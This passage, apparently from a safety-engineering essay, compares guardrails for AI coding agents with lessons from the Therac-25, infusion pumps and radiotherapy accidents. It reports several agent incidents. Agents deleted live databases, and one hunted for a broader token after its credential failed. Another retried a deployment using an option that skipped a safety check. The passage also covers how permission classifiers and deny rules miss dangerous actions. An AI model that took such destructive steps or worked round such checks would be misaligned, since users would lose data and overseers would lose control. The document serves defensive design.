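Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane says they could not, and that each one had full power. Abdelwahab gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed.

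Railway is probably right that a narrower token existed, but that only partly answers Crane. The limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains has to work on the live site, so it might still have been able to delete the live database.

Abdelwahab also says the backups were only hidden from the customer and Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway restored. The off-site copies are the only safeguard in this incident that the agent's token apparently couldn't reach. But PocketOS hadn't arranged them and, more than 30 hours after the deletion, still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything.

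### Deny rules that didn't deny

Crane's post argues that the systems an agent calls should enforce the rules, because written rules are only advice. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes a developer who went beyond written advice by setting deny rules in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The rules covered dangerous commands, including the deletion of Git branches (separate lines of work in a code project). The tool listed 14 deny rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the failure, and the developer recovered the branch from a remote copy.

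According to *Fix(policy): fix commandPrefix matching by preserving spaces and hyphens in regex patterns* (Famous077, 2026), Gemini CLI turned each rule into a search pattern and compared it with the command, but the pattern never matched because of how the program handled spaces and hyphens. An automated reviewer agreed with this diagnosis, but no maintainer reviewed the proposed fix, and the project closed it after 14 days under a general policy on outside contributions.

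If the diagnosis is right, the rules did not fail safely. A deny list permits any command it doesn't match, so a matching error lets the dangerous command through unnoticed. The same error in an allow list would have blocked harmless commands as well, and the developer would have noticed within minutes.

The developer had checked the list of rules, which showed that the program had loaded them, but only an attempted deletion could show whether it enforced them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends testing both what a barrier blocks and what it allows. The first test attempts the forbidden action with the agent's ordinary access, to confirm that the enforcing system refuses it. The second uses the temporary access meant for changes, to confirm that the intended action works while related destructive actions still fail. The developer needed only a throwaway branch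 to run these tests.

Yan collected 30 incidents with three coding agents. Only 3 were outright failures like this one, where the user understood the control correctly but it didn't hold. In 17, the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. In one of these, a "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a user's permission settings for three days while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem. Yan chose well-documented cases and classified them alone, so the numbers don't show how common each kind of incident is.

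Some gaps in these barriers are documented. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* page warns that rules placed in a project's own folder "will not have any effect". A user who missed that warning could write careful rules there without blocking any of the agent's actions.

### Barriers a team can build

The most direct equivalent of the Therac-20's circuits is a *scoped credential*, which works only for certain operations or on certain resources. Like Salomon and colleagues, Jarmak recommends read-only access by default. Each change then needs a separate credential that covers one operation on one target, such as returning one service to a named earlier version, and expires after use. The system that receives the request enforces the limit, so it holds even if the agent misread the task or followed a malicious instruction. A token that could only edit domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

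Scoped credentials don't stop an agent from leaking what it can read, or from doing damage within its scope. They also fail if the agent can get broader authority indirectly, for example by taking on an administrator's role, editing the access policy, finding a stored token or asking a more powerful service to act for it. A list of the agent's official tools doesn't show these routes, so the shop in the migration example had to list every credential on the machine.

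The main drawbacks of an independent barrier are delay and extra administration. If every small step needs its own approval, people start approving by reflex. Restricting read access too far can also cause problems. Jarmak cites one organisation whose agents made poor decisions because narrow permissions kept them from seeing part of the system. The evidence is thin, as Jarmak found incident reports and accounts from single organisations but no controlled comparison of these containment practices.

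With *separate production accounts*, the live system runs under a different account from the test system, and the two share no credentials. This is stronger than separate environments within one account. Railway's broadest tokens cover everything in the customer's account, so separating test from live inside that account does not restrict anyone who holds such a token. With two accounts, the token in the unrelated file could have done harm only if it belonged to the live account. The drawbacks are that the team must maintain two setups, which can drift apart, and that an agent investigating a live fault needs read-only access.

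*Delayed deletion* puts a waiting period between a deletion request and the loss of data. Railway now holds all deletions for 48 hours, including those requested by programs, and also delays deleting the backups. This protects against a mistaken request from any source, but only if someone notices in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed at once because his live service failed. A team that lost a rarely used archive might not have noticed until Monday.

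The delay also covers only deletions that pass through it. Railway can delay the deletion of a storage volume, but this doesn't stop an agent from logging in to the database and deleting a table inside the volume. The delay also uses storage and causes some confusion. In the support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon mistook the waiting period for a fault because the volumes still appeared in the list after deletion, and kept repeating the command. An agent could make the same mistake and try something more drastic, so the system's reply should make clear that the deletion has been scheduled.

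*Separately held backups* limit how much a team loses when every other barrier fails, though they don't block any action. Jarmak's rule is that no credential within the agent's reach should allow deleting or rewriting a backup, or shortening its retention period. The agent can still use a read-only status page to check when the last backup ran. A team that restores from a backup loses whatever changed since it was made, and the restore takes time.

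Backups are weakest against damage that nobody sees. In one of Yan's cases, an agent wrote an invisible faulty character into a file. The file went into version control and the backups, and the user noticed the problem only days later, so restoring from backup brought the corruption back. A team therefore needs some older copies as well as a recent one.

A *sandbox* can use ordinary file ownership. Jarmak assigns the project's files to a different user account, so the operating system blocks the agent's attempts to change them. A sandbox could have stopped the PocketOS deletion at two points, by hiding the unrelated file or blocking the connection to Railway. It does not protect files the agent is allowed to change.

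Sandboxes also block legitimate work. An agent without network access can't download the packages it needs. Yan describes users of OpenAI's Codex whose agents couldn't delete files even after the users had chosen full access and approved the exact deletions. A hidden per-task setting overrode the visible one, and the only explanation was that a policy had blocked the command. People who run into enough of these refusals are likely to look for a way to turn the sandbox off.

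Filters that look for dangerous commands are a poor substitute for any of these barriers, because they check a command's text and different commands can do the same harm. The PocketOS deletion was an ordinary web request, so a filter that watched for file deletion commands would have let it through. Filters also block useful work. McKinney's *Remove git commands from dangerous command checks* describes a change that removed Git commands from Codex's list of dangerous commands because the check was stopping developers' routine tasks. The change may well have been right for most users, but anyone who relied on the filter to protect their branches lost that protection.

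### Whether software can guard against software

Everything in the previous section is software except the physically disconnected backup, whereas the Therac-20 had fuses. Using one program to guard another that a team distrusts arguably only moves the problem, and the Gemini CLI case supports this objection. So does another of Yan's cases, in which Codex was supposed to hide certain settings from the agent's commands, but a cached copy restored them after the filter had removed them.

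Leveson and Turner expected every complex program to contain another bug, but they wrote that protection against software errors can be built into software as well as hardware. They held more firmly to the rule that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. The Therac-25 did not meet that rule because the program that controlled the beam was also the main check on it.

Hardware barriers can have faults too. After the Hamilton accident, AECL found that one broken connection in the turntable's switches could give the computer an ambiguous position. The pin that locked the turntable could also extend when the turntable was far out of place, giving a second false signal. In 1987, FDA reviewers noticed that AECL had reversed the "high" and "low" signals in its description of the new interlock circuit. The Therac-20's circuits were valuable because they did one simple job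 and didn't share the program's faults. Using hardware helped with both, but a software barrier can have the same properties.

A database's permission system comes fairly close to being an independent barrier. It doesn't receive the agent's instructions or reasoning. It checks whether the account may perform the requested operation, whichever program is connecting. A bug in the permission system causes a loss only if it coincides with a dangerous command from the agent.

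The barrier's effectiveness depends heavily on its separation from the agent. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent tries to delete live data in 1 task out of 100, and the permission system wrongly allows 1 such command in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, the team loses data in 1 task out of 100,000. But if in 1 task out of 10,000 the agent tries to delete live data and also finds an administrator's token that bypasses the permissions, the token causes ten times as many losses as the permission system's own errors. Finding and removing the token would then prevent more losses than improving the permission system.

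Independence is a matter of degree. Deny rules inside a coding agent are separate from the language model but belong to the same product, so one faulty update can break both. If the agent can edit the file that contains the rules, they also fail the requirement that the agent can't reset them. An operating system's sandbox is more independent, and permissions managed by a different company are more independent still. An off-site copy under another account shares almost nothing with the agent.

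The objection is strongest where agents differ from the Therac-25. The Yakima operator got past the turntable check by chance, but a coding agent that meets an obstacle often tries another way to finish the task. When the PocketOS agent's credential failed, it looked for a token. In one of Yan's cases, Claude Code couldn't move some folders because the destination wasn't empty, so it deleted the originals, and the user lost five projects.

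An agent that retries blocked actions can turn a rare gap in a barrier into a likely failure. If it tried an action 256 times against a check that failed once in 256 attempts on average, it would have about a 63% chance of getting through, and a program can make that many attempts in minutes. A barrier for an agent has to refuse the same request every time. After repeated attempts it should lock, as the single-pulse circuit did after one bad pulse, and stay locked until a person has looked at it.

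Some platforms don't offer permissions fine enough for any of this, and may offer only a token that can do everything. Jarmak suggests putting a small service, like the shop's migration service, in front of such a platform, or moving the work to a disposable copy. If neither is practical, a person has to approve each destructive action.

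## Limits and approvals that people can override

When a person has to approve each destructive action, the safeguard depends on what that person notices before clicking. Hospitals have relied on decisions like this for decades. Infusion pumps are a useful first example because their software can either warn a nurse about a dose and let the nurse proceed, or block the dose.

### How a smart pump checks a dose

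On an ordinary pump, one wrong entry can multiply a dose many times. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes an order for nitroglycerin, a heart drug, in micrograms per minute. Someone programmed the pump in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the patient received 60 times the intended dose. A similar error can give a patient a 24-hour bag of heparin, which stops blood from clotting, in one hour.

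"Smart" pumps add what the newsletter calls a "test of reasonableness". The hospital loads each pump with a drug library, which lists the drugs it uses and the doses it considers reasonable for each. The check then works like this:

1. The nurse picks the drug from the library and enters the dose, along with the patient's weight if the dose depends on it.
2. The pump compares the entry with the library's limits for that drug.
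3. If the dose is past a *soft limit*, the pump shows a warning, and the nurse may correct the dose or continue.
4. If the dose is past a *hard limit*, the pump won't start until the nurse enters a different dose.

Suppose a library sets a soft limit for nitroglycerin of 200 micrograms per minute and a hard limit of 400. A nurse who means to give 10 but makes the unit mistake above would program 600, and the pump would reject the entry. A nurse who types 100 instead of 10 would get no warning, because 100 is a reasonable dose for some other patients. The hospital could lower the soft limit to catch that mistake, but then the pump would also warn about many doses that doctors had ordered.

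The library protects patients only if nurses use it. Many smart pumps can also run at a rate entered without a drug name, and then the pump has no limit to check the rate against. *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps* (Rothschild et al., 2005) followed heart surgery patients through periods with the pumps' checks on and periods with them off, and found no measurable drop in serious medication errors when the checks were on. The researchers thought this was partly because nurses had often bypassed the library or overridden its alerts. The trial is therefore good evidence that installing limits isn't enough, though it is weak evidence about how well limits work when nurses use them.

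### When the limit itself is faulty

In 2025, ICU Medical found in its own testing that one way of programming its Plum Duo pump could bypass the maximum-dose alert. The maximum is the highest dose the hospital lets anyone program for a drug dosed by weight or body surface area. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ICU Medical Plum* (2025) lists 1,701 affected pumps.

ICU Medical was still investigating the cause, but it told users who needed to change a patient's weight or body surface area to clear the program and start again. This suggests that the pump checked the dose once and didn't always check it again after a correction. For example, a dose of 2 milligrams per kilogram is 80 milligrams for a 40-kilogram patient, but 160 milligrams if the nurse corrects the weight to 80 kilograms.

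Approvals for coding agents can become outdated in the same way. If a developer approves a migration script and the agent then edits it to fix an error, the script that runs is not the one the developer read. The online shop's migration service can prevent this by storing the exact text the developer approved and running only that version.

Other faults in the same family of pumps show that limits can fail in different ways. Health Canada's *Plum Solo and Plum Duo Precision IV Pumps* reports that later versions of the software may fail to display a soft limit alert under certain conditions. This failure is silent, because users also see no alert when a dose is within the limits. According to FDA records, customers learned in November 2025 of a problem with the software that manages the drug library. Until an update arrived, pharmacists could check changes to the library, including changes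 to hard limits on dose rates, by other means, such as its version history.

ItsRecalled, a site that republishes recall notices, describes the opposite fault in Plum pumps. After giving a second drug through the same line, the pump can flush the line so that the rest of the drug reaches the patient. In some cases the pump wrongly reported a hard limit violation and blocked the nurse from programming the flush. Because a nurse can override a mistaken soft limit but not a mistaken hard one, teams need to be surer of a hard limit before they set it.

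### The Therac-25 operator's screen

The Therac-25 stopped in one of two ways when its software detected a fault. A "treatment suspend" forced the operator to reset the whole machine. A "treatment pause" let the operator continue with the same settings by pressing one key, "P" for proceed. According to Leveson and Turner, operators could do this up to five times before the machine suspended the treatment.

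The messages gave operators little help in deciding. Some consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual didn't mention these numbers, and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them.

When the machine in Tyler overdosed its first patient, the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on the side of the machine defined as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low, two problems that call for opposite responses. The screen also showed that only 6 of the 202 requested units had been delivered, and the machine had only paused, which indicated a minor problem. The operator couldn't see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, and she pressed P to proceed with the treatment.

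Experience had taught operators to do that. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days the machine there produced an average of 40 dose-rate faults, which staff attributed to underdoses. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, most of which did not involve patient safety. Her training had also led her to believe that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

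In November 1985, after the Hamilton overdose, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend the treatment, which would have stopped operators from retrying with one keypress. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. A lower cap is little protection when a single retry can do harm, as in Tyler, where the first press of the key fired the beam again.

AECL had already weakened another check to save operators time. The operator set up part of the treatment by hand in the treatment room and then typed the same values at the console. The software compared the two sets of values and displayed "verified" if they matched. When operators complained that typing took too long, AECL let them press the return key to copy the treatment room values instead. Copied values always matched, so "verified" no longer meant that anyone had entered them twice.

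### Thirty-nine pills

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy at the University of California, San Francisco's children's hospital was supposed to take one dose of Septra, a common antibiotic. But the hospital's electronic record called for 38.5 doses, according to MDedge, and every physician, pharmacist and nurse involved carried out the order.

GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) describes how the nurse looked at 39 wrapped pills and thought the dose seemed large. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Then she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39. She wondered whether the boy was part of a research programme, and gave him all the pills. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that he had a major seizure hours later.

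The barcode scan reliably checked that the pills matched the order, but it couldn't detect an error in the order itself. As with the copied values on the Therac-25, the check compared the order with information taken from it. Several people also handled the prescription, but they all relied on the same record, so they provided much less protection than several independent checks would have.

In another case, a pharmacist overrode a correct software warning. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a woman who took digoxin, a heart drug. Her medication list gave the dose as 0.0625 without a unit. When she moved to a rehabilitation facility, the order there was for 625 micrograms a day instead of 62. The pharmacist entered the dose, and the computer warned that it exceeded the daily maximum. Hospital policy required a call to the prescribing doctor,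 but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling. The patient received ten times the intended dose and died.

The two cases call for different fixes. The nurse in San Francisco needed an easy way to pause the order while someone with fresh information looked at it. The pharmacist already had a rule that would have supplied that information, but the software accepted the override whether or not anyone had called the doctor. Requiring the doctor to confirm the dose in the system first would have made the soft limit much harder to dismiss by habit.

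### Permission prompts for coding agents

Coding agents interrupt their users far more often than a good alarm system would. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company later reported 97%. As with the Therac-25's P key, agreeing is nearly always harmless, so users learn to agree.

In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition made testers worse at catching dangerous commands, but even fresh testers let through about five out of six, so showing people fewer prompts would not be enough to make them good reviewers.

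People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This is some reason to ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each command. It doesn't prove that people spot danger in plans, because a user may reject a plan for being clumsy or for solving the wrong problem.

By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can start almost any other command, so a rule that looks narrow can remove nearly every check. Users with such rules are in a similar position to a nurse who runs a pump without the drug library.

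The prompts do guard against a real problem. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on harmless tasks and recorded actions the user hadn't authorised. In one task, the user asked only for a database migration, but all four agents opened a file that held credentials for a live database and copied them into files they were writing.

Across 10,000 runs, 19.51% included an unauthorised action. The researchers steered the runs towards the situations that caused the most trouble and added small nudges to the tasks, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. The rate ranged from 4.8% for the best combination of agent program and model to 57.2% for the worst. The agent program explained 56% of the variation and the model 21%, so a team that wants fewer unauthorised actions may gain more from changing the agent program than from changing the model.

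The migration task also shows a weakness of asking for approval one action at a time. Opening a project file and writing one are each harmless on their own. The harm came from what the agent carried from the first file to the second, and an approval prompt for either step would probably have looked routine.

### Replacing the user with a classifier

Anthropic introduced auto mode because people were approving actions by reflex. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without review, so the copied credentials could have got through if the agent used its ordinary file tools. A second model, called a classifier, reviews most other actions in the user's place, including shell commands and web requests.

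The classifier receives what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, because malicious instructions usually arrive there.

Each action first gets a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags the action, the classifier reasons about it before making a final decision. Anthropic tested both arrangements on three sets of actions.

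| Arrangement | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Unauthorised dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. The quick check alone would stop about 9 of the 10 but also block about 850 harmless actions. With the second look, the classifier would stop about 8 and block about 40 harmless actions. Even then, only about one block in six would be correct, so a user who looks into the blocks would mostly find false alarms.

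The 17% comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which the classifier missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tried a force-push, which can overwrite the project's saved history. The request didn't cover that action. A human approver can make the same mistake by agreeing to an action because it relates to the task, without asking whether the task requires it.

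In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. These figures imply that both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110. Together they would have blocked 943, six more than the classifier alone.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They should have caught about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too. A hurried human approval is therefore a poor second barrier behind the classifier, at least for commands like these.

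Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

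Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This doesn't contradict the experiment, which measured people clicking through routine prompts on someone else's code. A database owner who reads one migration script a week would probably do better, but Anthropic didn't test this, so a team shouldn't assume that its own reviewers are careful just because the stakes are high.

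When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and instructions to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is available. This stop resembles the lock that an agent's barrier needs, but it can come too late. If an agent made three different dangerous attempts and each had a 17% chance of getting through, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one succeeded.

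### What people think a control covers

People who decide not to watch an agent closely are usually relying on some control, which they may have misunderstood. In 17 of the 30 incidents that Yan collected, the user couldn't see what a control covered or what enforced it. Only 3 were outright failures, like that of the Gemini CLI deny rules.

One user put safety rules in a subfolder of a project, as Claude Code's documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one specific tool. But in auto mode, Claude Code instructed the agent to prefer shell commands, so the agent edited files in the subfolder without loading the rules. A test that used the file tool would have missed this problem because the rules would have loaded and worked.

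In 5 of the incidents, the user mistook a written instruction for an enforced rule. One Gemini CLI user asked the agent to leave recent files alone, show a list of old ones and then delete them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, and the user had no backup. The instruction was unpunctuated and ambiguous, but users shouldn't need perfect grammar to keep their files safe. A program that blocked every deletion until the user had seen the list would have worked however the agent interpreted the instruction. The other 5 incidents involved something the user didn't know the agent or tool could do.

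None of the 30 people reported noticing the problem before the action began. Nine noticed during the action, 5 afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred.

Yan included an incident only if the agent's action, or a change in its controls, had real consequences, so someone who spotted a dangerous command and refused it would usually have had nothing to report. The zero therefore doesn't show that people never catch problems in advance. The split between 9 and 16 is more informative, because it suggests that when prevention has failed, people often find out too late to limit the damage.

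Stopping the agent didn't always help either. The user's response fully contained the problem in 6 incidents, partly contained it in 8 and failed in 8. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unwanted edits. The agent stopped editing, but then tried to undo its changes with a command that can also destroy unsaved work, without checking for any first. A Codex user who met a safety block pressed "Continue", and the logs contain 15 identical failures. Like the P key, the button let the user proceed without showing whether the cause of the problem was gone.

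Yan's counts are a poor guide to how common each problem is because of how the cases were chosen. Yan searched public issue reports, which mostly come from experienced developers, and used a program to rank them by how much useful detail they seemed to contain. Yan made decisions on 106 reports and left 510 promising ones unread, although each new batch still revealed new kinds of fault. Yan also skipped a planned check of whether the classification was consistent. The individual cases are more reliable than the counts because other people had reproduced many of the faults.

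### Choosing between a limit, an approval and no prompt

A team can sort an agent's actions by how much harm they could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, and whether a program can detect when an action is wrong.

A **hard limit** suits actions that could cause severe or permanent harm and that the agent's task never requires. No migration requires the agent to delete backups, switch off logging or widen its own permissions, so the shop can forbid all three without slowing any work. If one is ever necessary, a person with separate credentials can do it outside the agent.

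Who can lift a limit matters as much as what it forbids. Claude Code's auto mode has "hard deny" rules for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service, which the classifier should block even if the user asks for them. These rules bind the agent, but the user can get around them by switching to another mode with a keystroke. They also depend on the classifier recognising the action, and in Anthropic's earlier test it missed 5.7% of invented data leaks. For a critical system, a hard limit should be built into the credentials or the system that receives the request.

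A **soft limit** suits an action that is unusual but sometimes right, when a mistake would be recoverable. The shop's migration service might warn when a script would change far more rows than the developer expected. The warning has to go to a person, because a warning that the agent can override gives about as much protection as a written instruction. Anthropic has seen an agent retry a deployment that had failed a safety check, using an option that skipped the check.

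The team should also record overrides and the reasons for them. If people override a particular warning almost every time, the limit that triggers it is probably set wrong, and if it is left unchanged, they will learn to ignore other warnings too.

An **approval** suits a serious action that is sometimes necessary, when the decision depends on facts a program can't judge. For example, before an agent deletes a column from the live database, someone has to know whether the old data still matters. Approvals should be rare. If its developers approve dozens of actions a day, the shop should find out which approvals a limit could replace.

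It is best to show **no prompt** for actions that are harmless or easy to undo, such as reading the database's structure or testing a migration on a disposable copy. The system should still log these actions. Prompting for them can do harm by training people to approve requests out of habit.

For the shop, the result might look like this:

| Action | Control | Who can let it through |
|---|---|---|
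| Edit a migration script or run it on the test copy | No prompt, but a log entry | Nobody needs to |
| Change ten times as many live rows as the developer expected | Soft limit | The developer, with a written reason |
| Delete a live column or table | Approval of the exact script | The database's owner |
| Delete a backup or change the agent's own permissions | Hard limit | Nobody through the agent |

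The second row assumes that the database can undo the change. If it can't, the action belongs in the third row.

### What an approval request must show

"Malfunction 54" is a good example of what to avoid, and so is a prompt that shows only a long shell command and a button. Someone deciding in a few seconds needs to know what will happen, to which system, and whether anyone can reverse it. A useful request from the shop's migration service might read:

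> This action would delete the table "customers" on the LIVE database. It holds 48,210 rows, and the shop last wrote to it two minutes ago. The last backup that passed a restore test is three hours old. The developer asked to "remove the leftover test tables".

A reader can see at once that the action doesn't match the request. The command alone would have shown only that the agent was trying to delete a table called "customers", which might have been a test table.

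The facts in the request should come from the system that the action will change, because a description written by the agent will repeat the agent's own mistake. An agent that has confused the live database with the test copy will say that it is deleting test data. The approver, like the nurse with the barcode scanner, would then be checking an error against a copy of the same error. The migration service can query the database for the number of rows in the table and when they last changed, and it can quote the developer's words from the original task.

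An unusual number should be shown next to the usual one. A line such as "39 pills; the usual dose is 1" would have been much harder to dismiss than the number 39 alone. For a migration, the comparison might be between the number of rows the script will change and the number that similar scripts have changed.

The request should also state exactly what the approval covers. Approval for one script on one database shouldn't extend to a later version, another database or a second attempt after an error. If the action fails partway, the service should report what has changed before it offers a retry. The operators in Hamilton and Tyler had a retry key but no reliable information about what the machine had already done to the patient.

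Finally, saying no has to be easy. The nurse in San Francisco had the right suspicion, but acting on it meant interrupting a busy colleague. A "hold" button next to "approve" could pause the action and send the request to the database's owner while the agent continues with other work. If nobody answers, the action shouldn't run.

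## Testing the agent and its safeguards before use

The online shop now has a migration service, limits on what its agent can do and a short list of approvals, but it still has to find out whether they work. Hospitals have to do the same with radiotherapy software. Two of them treated patients using a faulty plan because nobody had checked the computer's output against an outside source.

### Two errors that an independent check could have caught

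The National Oncology Institute in Panama used planning software to calculate how long each patient should spend in the beam. Staff shielded healthy tissue with blocks and traced the blocks' outlines into the software, which accepted at most four blocks per beam. When a doctor wanted five, the physicists got around the limit in August 2000 by tracing several blocks as if they were one. The software accepted this but calculated treatment times about twice the correct length.

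The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) reports that the hospital treated 28 patients this way before it found the error in March 2001. Eight of them had died by the time the agency's team of experts visited, and the radiation probably caused at least five of those deaths.

The physicists traced one loop along the inner edges of the blocks and another along the outer edges. The software calculated about the right treatment time if the loops ran in opposite directions, but twice that if they ran in the same direction. It displayed the same correct-looking diagram of the blocks in both cases and gave no warning.

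Two physicists at the hospital double-checked and signed the charts, but they looked for copying mistakes and assumed the computer's times were correct. In November 2000, doctors noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the charts. The physicists found nothing wrong because the charts matched the computer's output.

Outside auditors visited in February 2001, while the overdoses were continuing. They tested the software with an open beam, a wedge-shaped filter and a single block, and the measured doses were within 2.1% of the prescribed ones. Nobody had told them about the new way of entering blocks, so they didn't test it. One hand calculation or one measurement in a water tank would have exposed the error at any time after August 2000.

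The IAEA team later found the cause by changing one thing at a time. It entered one small block in a corner of the beam, where it should hardly affect the dose in the middle, and traced it with two loops in the same direction. The calculation was still badly wrong, so the double loop caused the error, not the number of blocks.

In March 2005, a computer at a New York hospital crashed while a physicist was saving changes to the radiation plan of a patient with tongue cancer, according to the *New York Times* article *Radiation Offers New Cures, and Ways to Do Harm* (Bogdanich, 2010). The computer did not store the instructions for the collimator, a set of movable metal leaves that shape the beam. The leaves stayed wide open for three sessions, and the patient received about seven times the prescribed dose. The hospital tested the plan only after the third session, and the test showed that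 the leaves were open. The patient died in 2007.

In Panama, an experienced physicist could have noticed that treatment times were about double the usual ones. Plans like the one in New York are much harder to judge by eye. *Minimizing the Risk of Unintended Exposure from Newer Radiation Therapy Technologies*, guidance from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, notes that such collimators can have 80 or more computer-controlled leaves, and that staff may no longer be able to tell by common sense when something is wrong. Long scripts written by a coding agent are hard to review for much the same reason.

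### The record behind the DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club with a command that worked as designed. The developer's account, alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), explains why the command removed the wrong things. He managed his cloud servers with Terraform, a program that creates, changes and removes them to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a "state file".

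1. The developer had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of any existing systems, so it began building duplicates.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the Terraform folder from his old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the older one, which described the live course platform.
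4. The agent then proposed a "terraform destroy" command, on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. The developer let it run.

Terraform deleted everything listed in the older record, including the database, the network and the servers. The automatic backups were also deleted. The cloud provider, AWS, found a copy that the developer couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

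The agent's argument for using Terraform sounded reasonable and would have been right with the other state file. As in Panama, someone had to check the result against an independent source. Terraform can list what a destroy command would remove. The developer could have compared that list with AWS's record of what the agent had created that evening, and a database with two and a half years of coursework would have stood out.

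The developer also blamed himself for relying on backups without fully testing a restore. Every night, a program now builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query, such as counting the rows in one table. This is a good test of whether the restore works at all, but it could miss damage to other tables. He also moved the state file to shared storage, and he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

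### What the FDA expects from validation

FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) calls for device makers to provide objective evidence that their software's specifications match users' needs and that the software consistently meets those specifications. Testing provides only part of that evidence. The maker also has to document requirements, analyse risks and review the design as it develops.

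Several of the guidance's testing rules apply directly to agents. Testers should write down the expected result before running a test. They should test unusual inputs as well as normal ones, and run some tests at the user's site with the equipment the user will have. People other than the programmers should do the checking because, according to the guidance, "self-validation is extremely difficult".

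In September 2025, the FDA replaced the section of its 2002 software validation principles that covered software device makers use in production and quality systems. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* now ties the amount of testing to the risk. If a failure could compromise safety, the maker should normally use scripted tests with defined expected results. For lower risks, a knowledgeable person can test the software without a script. The 2002 principles still apply to software inside devices.

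Radiotherapy departments divide the work between seller and user. The ICRP describes *acceptance*, in which the hospital checks that a new machine meets the specifications in the purchase contract, and *commissioning*, in which it calibrates and adapts the machine for its own patients. A mistake in commissioning can affect every patient treated on the machine afterwards. An agent vendor's published safety tests are closer to acceptance, so the shop still has to do its own commissioning with its own database, credentials and migration service.

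AECL, which made the Therac-25, counted use of its software as testing. According to Leveson and Turner, its quality assurance manager told a meeting of Therac-25 users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When the users questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

Hours of use are weak evidence of safety because nobody chooses the inputs to expose faults or checks each result against a known answer. The Therac-25's operators rarely made the fast correction that caused the Tyler overdoses, and when they did, the machine registered an underdose. A team's report that its agent has completed 1,000 migrations without trouble is similarly weak evidence unless someone checked the data after each one.

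### What formal models of infusion pumps proved

Tests sample a program's behaviour, whereas a formal proof covers every case in a mathematical model of it. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) applied formal proof to the software of a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. They started from a reference model and safety requirements that the FDA had provided. A typical requirement for such a pump is that it must not give an extra dose while an alarm is active.

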